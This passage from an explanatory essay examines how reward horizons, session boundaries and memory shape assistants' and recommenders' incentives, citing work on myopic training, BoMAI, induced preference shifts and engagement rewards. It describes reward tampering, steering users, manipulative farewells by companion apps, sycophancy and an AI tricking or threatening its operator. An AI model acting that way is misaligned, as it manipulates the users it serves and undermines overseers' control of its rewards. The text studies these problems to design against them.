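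When Farquhar and colleagues removed approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the puzzle. But it tampered less than an agent with very noisy approval, so approval that is a bad enough forecast can be less safe than no approval.

The puzzle has a safe range of horizons because tampering takes more steps than the honest solution. In another version, with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before tampering appeared. Farquhar and colleagues point out that developers won't know in practice how many steps a reward hack takes, so they would have to choose a cautious horizon. Conversations may not have a safe range at all, because steering a user doesn't have to take longer than helping them. In the example above, the nudge is rewarded as quickly as the clarifying question.

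### Rewards beyond the cut-off

A cut-off can be combined with approval. In what Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia, training maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴹr_M + a

where a is the overseer's approval for the first step beyond the cut-off. A tutor trained this way could earn credit for how well the student actually does in her next three replies, plus an overseer's forecast for the rest of the lesson. The overseer would make that forecast from a later point in the lesson, when less of it remains uncertain.

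Scores beyond the cut-off can still affect training indirectly. If M is 1, each answer is credited with its own score and the next one's. The first answer's credit then depends on how the system writes the second, and training has shaped the second answer partly to raise the score of the third. The third score can therefore affect what the system learns to do in the first answer, although it never appears in that answer's sum. Farquhar and colleagues call this effect hard to predict, but expect it to be more benign than optimising for later rewards directly. The grid puzzle probably could not show the effect, because the planning method used there assumes that every later step inside the window is also chosen without counting rewards beyond the window's end.

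A longer horizon does not always earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that counts one step ends with a total of 91 and an agent that counts two ends with −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce those totals. With these rewards, the one-step agent takes the first path because 1 is more than −1, and it happens to reach the 100. The two-step agent takes the second path because the first two rewards there add up to 9 rather than −9, and it then loses 100 on the third step.

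### What a shorter horizon can cost

With an accurate model of the world, a short horizon can only lose reward compared with a full one, and the question is how much. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for features of a problem that limit the loss. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate the resulting limit as

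loss ≤ (δ/2) × κ × (γ* − γ) / [(1 − γ*) × (1 − γ* × (1 − δ/2))]

Here γ is the discount factor used for planning, and γ* is one so high that raising it further would not change the best policy. κ is the largest difference in value between two situations, as the short-sighted planner measures value. δ, the action variation, measures how much the choice of action can change what happens next, from 0, where actions make no difference, to 2, where they can change it completely.

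If δ is 0, the loss is 0, so an agent can ignore the future without earning less. Lefebvre and Durand conclude that scoring each recommendation separately makes sense for a recommender system if today's recommendation does not affect the outcome of later ones.

The same formula applies to per-question scoring, where γ is 0. Suppose each answer scores between 0 and 1 and γ* is 0.9, so a conversation is worth at most 10 points. If the choice of answer can shift the probabilities of what the questioner does next by at most 10 percentage points, δ is 0.2 and per-question scoring loses at most about 4.7 points. If it can shift them by only 1 percentage point, the loss is at most about 0.8. These losses include any points the system could have gained by steering, since the formula counts all reward, however it is earned. Where answers have little influence on later questions, a short horizon gives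 up little useful help and also prevents little steering.

Discounting is especially harmful when an agent has to gather several pieces of information before it can act well. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that gives extra value to information with one that plans only for reward. In two tasks that require several observations, a diagnosis problem and a choice between uncertain payoffs, the two agents behaved identically at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.99, the information-seeking agent's success rate was 7 percentage points higher in the diagnosis task and 22 points higher in the payoff task. Most of the change came between 0.95 and 0.99. An assistant that needs to ask five clarifying questions before it can help may therefore need a much higher discount factor than one that needs to ask only one. At 0.99, the steering in the example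 above is easily worthwhile.

### When a shorter horizon does better

Agents rarely have an accurate model of the world. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed that an agent that learns its model from limited data can earn more by planning over a shorter horizon than the one it will be judged on. They distinguish the discount factor used to evaluate the agent, γₑ, from the one it plans with, γ. With high probability, the loss is at most the sum of two parts.

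The first part is R × [1/(1 − γₑ) − 1/(1 − γ)], where R is the highest reward for one step. Since 1/(1 − γ) is a common measure of the horizon in steps, this part is the number of steps the planner neglects, multiplied by R. With γₑ at 0.99 and γ at 0.9, the planner neglects 100 − 10 = 90 steps, so this part is 90R.

The second part comes from errors in the learned model:

[2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[log(2 × S × A × Π / p) / 2n]

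S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each situation, and p is the small probability that the limit fails. Π is the number of policies that could be best for some version of the world, given the known rewards. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, because the agent chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. As γ rises, Π grows to nearly the total number of policies, and the agent has more chances to choose one that looks good only because of chance patterns in its data. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the second part by at least 25.

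Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten situations and two actions, judging the agents with γₑ set to 0.99. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 recorded sequences of ten steps. They found the same pattern with a hard cut-off on planning depth in a game of collecting rock samples, where the agent estimated each move's value by sampling possible futures. A medium depth worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

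More recent systems that plan with learned models have similar limits. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four simulated control tasks. At 20 steps, accumulated prediction errors made performance on three of the tasks 9% to 86% lower than at the system's usual horizon. Planning also took more than three times as long.

When an assistant trains against simulated users, those users are its model of the world. Suh and colleagues found that multi-turn training against a role-playing chatbot sometimes did worse than single-turn training, which fits this pattern, although they did not vary the horizon. Lefebvre and Durand suggest that short horizons may be especially useful when an agent cannot observe everything that matters, as is always the case for an assistant talking to a person.

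These results concern prediction errors. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish such errors from reward hacking, which can occur even if an agent predicts the world perfectly. Better data about users would reduce the errors and make longer horizons more useful, but it would also help an assistant predict which nudges work. Designers who choose the best-performing horizon would therefore lengthen it just as it became easier for the assistant to learn to steer users.

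### Measured gains in recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the next post, video or podcast a person sees, provide evidence from real users. These systems usually score each item by the immediate response it is likely to get, such as a click. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared such a system with one trained on the discounted sum of responses over a whole session. They used the existing system's predictions to simulate users, trained the new system on that simulation, and tested both on a live video platform. With the new system, the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds rose by 15.81%, and session depth rose by 4.71% among sessions with at least ten interactions.

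This is a substantial gain, but the new system also had extra training, so the horizon may not explain all of it. The paper's stated goal is user satisfaction, but the measure is what people watched.

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe a related method at Pinterest, a site where people browse and save images called pins. The method credits a recommended pin for what the user saves, downloads or captures later in the session, and discounts later actions. Engagement and retention improved in live tests, and Pinterest now uses the method in its home feed, search, related pins and notifications.

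Before choosing these rewards, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became regular users, active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Clicking on many pins seemed to predict this change, but the relationship reversed once the researchers adjusted for how many pins each person had seen. Saving pins and exploring related ones still predicted it after the same adjustment. The median time to return was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions longer than five minutes. These are correlations, and people who already liked the site may have done more of everything.

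Longer sessions, like return visits to ChatGPT, do not show whether people benefited. A pin may have helped someone planning a kitchen find what she needed, or it may have drawn her to a subject with endless attractive pictures.

A system can also take account of distant results without crediting a recommendation for everything that follows. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a live test of a podcast recommendation system that used early signs of how much people would listen over 60 days. As with ratings given in hindsight, each recommendation was credited only with its own results, in this case the listening that could be traced to it. Among recent shows, the new system appears to have moved recommendations toward those that kept their listeners.

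Results such as subscription renewals are too rare to train a whole system, so Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, propose training at two speeds. They use plentiful short-term feedback to produce a small family of systems, for example with different weights on clicks and likes, and scarce long-term feedback only to choose among them. In a numerical example with 50 adjustable values, they set 49 with short-term feedback and one with long-term feedback, which reduced the long-term data needed by about 98%. They intend the method for chatbots and tutors as well. It would recover some delayed benefits, but the slower training is an outer loop, with the risks that Krueger and colleagues found.

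### Gains that come from changing the user

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used simulated users whose preferences they could read directly. Unlike Krueger and colleagues' simulated news readers, these users shifted toward preferences they expected the system to satisfy. Some preferences also made the users' choices more predictable, so the users were easier to please.

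Carroll, Dragan and colleagues scored each system's recommendations against users' preferences at the time, the preferences they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They also trained versions that gave all three measures equal weight, which penalises a system for shifting users' preferences.

| System | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
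|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system produced 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The short-horizon system also shifted preferences, though much less. With the penalty, the long-horizon system produced less engagement than the unpenalized short-horizon system, which suggests that its advantage had come mainly from changing users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would learn to do this, and the results therefore cannot show how common the problem is on real sites.

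The long-horizon system with the penalty scored best on both other measures, well ahead of the short-horizon system with the same penalty. Planning ahead was therefore useful once the reward accounted for changes in users. Planning ahead with the penalty also worked when the researchers replaced the true simulation with a model learned from users' past choices. But a penalty on changed preferences discourages welcome changes too. It would suit a video site better than a tutor, whose student may come to enjoy a subject she disliked at first.

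### Influence that pays at once

So far, a shorter horizon has mostly meant less steering. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show that it can also mean more steering, and they identify three ways in which the horizon matters.

A longer horizon allows an agent to learn kinds of influence that take many steps, and gives the later gains from influence more time to outweigh the initial loss. In their example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He dislikes the first such recommendation, which scores −100, but it changes his preferences and each later one scores 100. The total is zero after two steps, so the influence is worthwhile from the third. They prove a more general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences, where the change can't be reversed. If the new preferences allow a higher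 average reward in the long run, changing the original ones is always optimal with a long enough horizon, however large the initial loss.

The third effect is in the opposite direction, since a longer horizon can account for later harms that a short one leaves out. Clickbait raises engagement now but reduces the user's trust later. In Carroll, Foote and colleagues' example, a system chooses clickbait only if it optimizes for the present step alone. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

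Clickbait is a fourth move, in addition to the three from the start of this section. Suppose an exaggerated answer gains 0.1 of a point now but lowers the score of each of the next 20 answers by 0.05, because the questioner trusts the system less. Training encourages clickbait at any discount factor below about 0.67, including zero, and encourages the original form of steering above about 0.6. Every discount factor therefore encourages at least one of them, and those between about 0.6 and 0.67 encourage both. Using a cut-off has the same problem, because counting at most one further answer encourages clickbait and counting two or more encourages steering.

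## One score for a whole session

A cut-off moves with the conversation, so some later answers always count. Designers can instead stop credit at the end of the session, so that all its answers share credit for how it goes and nothing afterwards counts. The tutors trained with TutorRL and EDUARDO had session-level rewards of this kind, but their simulated students forgot everything between dialogues. A real questioner remembers, comes back and decides when to stop, so the boundary is harder to maintain.

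### A sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out an extreme version of the idea. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), is a mathematical construction that no real computer could run, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times over. BoMAI's computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints a message on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps, m, and at step j BoMAI chooses the message that maximises the expected value of

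rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_m

The sum does not discount rewards within the episode and excludes rewards from the next one. The operator can leave early by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and the remaining steps earn 0.

A clarifying question at the second step can therefore earn credit for every later answer in the episode. A plan to gain power outside the room earns nothing, because BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, when all the rewards are final. Armstrong and O'Rourke feared that an oracle scored on several questions could collude with itself to get released. This collusion would gain BoMAI no reward, because none can be earned after the door opens. Many exchanges can share credit safely in this sense, as long as no message can affect the outside world in a way that changes a reward that still counts.

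### What the two theorems need

The performance theorem compares BoMAI with a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes and chooses the messages. The chance of this is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, and it shrinks toward zero. If V is the expected reward for an episode, then with probability 1

lim inf (V_BoMAI − V_mentor) ≥ 0

In other words, for any margin, however small, BoMAI falls short of the mentor by more than that margin in only a finite number of episodes. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's way of acting are both among the hypotheses BoMAI starts with, and that its initial uncertainty is finite. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than the mentor, but that is speculation. The theorem also compares only reward within the episode, so it does not measure how much usefulness is lost because of the boundary.

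The safety theorem is harder to prove, because BoMAI must also come to believe that outside events cannot affect its reward. It might suspect that its real reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the number the operator types. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all the evidence. If BoMAI's real reward were the stored number, it could gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changes that number.

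To rule this out, Cohen and colleagues give a lower starting probability to models of the world that need more memory during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies the probability by β, a number below 1, so at β = 0.5 ten extra cells make a model about a thousand times less likely. A model in which the outside world affects the current reward has to track that world during the episode, whereas a model that treats the outside world as frozen can leave those calculations until the episode is over.

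The theorem states that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on models without such an outside path approaches 1. It assumes that every sufficiently accurate model with such a path takes more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. It gives no limit on how long this takes, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments about the period before then.

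In an extended version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) present some evidence for the memory assumption. For each of ten simulated control tasks, they found the smallest neural network that performed above the median. The widest layer ranged from 8 units for a pendulum with 3 state variables to 1,600 for a two-legged walker with 24. As they acknowledge, this evidence is weak because the tasks are separate, while the assumption compares a model of one room with a model of the same room and its surroundings.

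### Influence on the operator

Inside the room, BoMAI still gains by influencing the operator, who types the rewards. Cohen and colleagues point out that it has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell. They consider this fixable because, if an answer turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team can go back in and ask for the best argument against the next proposal. BoMAI could also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

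These replies concern catastrophes outside the session, and they barely apply to a system that steers its questioner during it. In the invented example, steering toward easier questions raises the system's score whenever at least two answers remain. In a session of ten answers, steering in the first adds 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 points, compared with 0.3 for a clarifying question. Withholding a solution never raises the score, because the benefit comes ten questions later, after the session has ended. For the last answer, only its own score counts, as under per-question scoring, so both the useful and the harmful incentives are strongest at the start.

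Cohen and colleagues describe two variants meant to produce correct answers rather than merely convincing ones. In one, two systems argue for "yes" and "no" in front of an operator who then decides, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the operator ends the session by estimating the probability of an event, and the system's score is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave to the actual outcome. An estimate of 90% scores −0.11 if the event occurs and −2.3 if it does not.

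In the second variant, BoMAI predicts the record of outcomes as if its own messages could not change that record. The variant can therefore use an outcome from after the session without rewarding the system for bringing it about. Someone should still choose the event before the conversation, because otherwise the system could raise its score by drawing the operator's attention to events that are easy to predict.

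Most assistants do not work in sealed rooms, so designers would have to create the boundary by fixing the session's length in advance, giving no reward for return visits, recording the user's goal and starting point beforehand, and preventing later sessions from changing the credit for earlier ones. Each of these conditions makes the assistant less useful in some way.

### When the system can move the end

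An ordinary conversation ends when the user stops replying, which depends partly on what the assistant says. If the length isn't fixed and an assistant averages 0.6 out of 1 per answer, ten more answers add 6 points to the session's total, while making the first ten answers perfect would add only 4.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that deliberately rewarded longer conversations. Several of the researchers worked at Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to fictional characters. They labelled a reply as engaging if the user went on to send more messages, and trained a small reward model to predict this label. The chatbot then drafted several replies, usually four, and the app sent the one with the highest prediction. Other versions of the reward model predicted whether the user would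 accept the reply without asking for a new one, or whether the user would both accept it and send more messages. The table shows changes over thirty days compared with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

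The reward that lengthened conversations most did the least to improve retention. Irvine and colleagues report conversations up to 70% longer and a rise in retention of more than 30%, but these figures come from different tests. In the test with the retention figure, conversations were only 16.8% longer. The labels covered only the next message or two, so even a reward with a very short horizon can encourage an assistant to postpone the end of a conversation.

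De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the responses used guilt, curiosity or other pressure to keep the user there. In an experiment, 1,161 people each chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They sent an average of 0.23 more messages after a neutral farewell, and 3.60 when the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left.

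Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Three-quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative farewell said again that they wanted to leave. De Freitas and colleagues did not examine how the companies trained their apps, so the audit cannot show that engagement rewards caused these responses. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps, at 13.5%, and a sixth app, designed for wellbeing, had none.

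With a fixed maximum length, an assistant can't gain by extending a session past the limit, but if it earns points for every answer, it still gains by keeping the user until then. If she leaves after four of ten answers, at 0.8 points each, it loses the 4.8 points it would have earned from the other six. Awarding 0.8 points for each unused answer would create the opposite problem, because an assistant that expected to score only 0.5 on each of her next few questions would gain by getting her to leave. A single score for the finished result avoids both problems, because the user can leave as soon as she has what she wanted without lowering the score.

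The limit still has drawbacks. Some problems need more time than the designers allowed, and near the end the assistant has little reason to ask questions or prepare for later work. A single score also makes it harder to tell which answers helped.

### Rewards for return visits

Even a session of fixed length provides little protection if the assistant gains when the user starts another one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 successive versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In reinforcement learning, the model was credited for a single reply to a fixed conversation history. But Meta compared each new version with the old one for a week, measuring how regularly people used it and how much they used it when they did. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved both measures, by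 up to 8.8% for regularity and 19.4% for amount of use.

Each reply received credit on its own, but the product target covered a week of visits, so the choice between versions could still favour an assistant that made people come back.

To keep the boundary, a company could not use return visits in the training reward or to choose between versions. It would lose a plentiful, easily collected sign of usefulness, since people often come back to things that help them. It could instead contact a random sample of users on a fixed date, whether or not they had returned, and ask if the first session had achieved its purpose. Those who had used the assistant in the meantime might have been influenced by it, and those who had stayed away would not be typical users.

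### A goal and a starting point on record

BoMAI's operator can type any reward at any time. If BoMAI persuades the operator to want something easier, it can earn the maximum reward for providing that. Scoring the whole session against a goal the operator recorded beforehand prevents this. The doctor in the earlier example could write down that she wants to know whether the drug works better at higher doses. If the agent then talked her out of the comparison, the score would be low because her question would remain unanswered.

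The same rule would penalise the agent for good advice. If it discovered a safety problem that made the dose question pointless and advised her to drop the question, the recorded goal would be unmet. A colleague who had not spoken to the agent could approve a new goal, but that takes time and requires someone who understands the work. If a writer is still deciding what her essay is about, any goal precise enough to score against might be wrong.

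If the score measures improvement, designers also need a starting point that the assistant cannot lower, such as EDUARDO's test before the dialogue. Such a test adds work for the user before she gets help, and a short one can miss progress on anything it does not cover.

### Memory and retraining

BoMAI remembers every earlier episode and uses what it learned, which the safety theorem allows. But rewarding an assistant's notes for improving later sessions breaks the boundary between sessions. Without that reward, an assistant has less reason to prepare for next week, and a tutor has less reason to gradually withdraw its help.

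One session can affect the next even when credit is cut off between them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people and gave several models a memory profile drawn from each person's conversations. When the models gave personal advice with these profiles, excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change significantly for GPT 5.1.

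Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, traced part of the problem to how memory systems shorten conversations. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a related question. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from an answer it had got right without any context to the one that matched the user's mistake.

| What the model received | Moral questions (%) | Science questions (%) |
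|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1 | 3.7 |
| Memories from MemOS | 34.3 | 2.6 |
| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2 | 3.5 |

The memory systems tended to keep the user's claim and lose the assistant's correction. When the user accepted the correction during the conversation, the rate for Mem0 on moral questions was only 6.9%.

Both studies show that beliefs carry over between sessions, but neither trained a model across sessions, so they don't show that an assistant learns to plant those beliefs. If an assistant encourages a user's mistaken belief on Monday, agreeing with it on Thursday may earn a good rating. As long as credit doesn't cross the boundary between sessions, that rating rewards only Thursday's answers.

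Erasing all memory would also remove its benefits. When the user's belief was correct, the model used memories from the three systems to correct between 38% and 43% of the science answers it had first got wrong. With the full conversation it corrected about 40%, so in this test keeping the transcript preserved the benefit and caused fewer mistakes than the memory systems did. However, the simulated conversations were short, and rereading years of transcripts before every answer would take more computation.

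Retraining can also carry credit from one session to another. Meta regularly uses recent conversations to train its next model, and Nie and colleagues report that it selects some training examples using the predicted chance that the user will continue within ten minutes. Developers can safely take the opening messages for new training from old conversations if they score each new reply only on its own session. But if they favour old replies whose users later came back, they reward those replies for what happened after the session ended.

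To prevent this, developers would have to make every score final when the session closes. But then they couldn't lower the score of a bad answer if the user discovered the mistake a week later. They could use her complaint to improve the judge that scores future sessions, but that judge would be predicting later results, and an assistant could learn to exploit the judge's errors.
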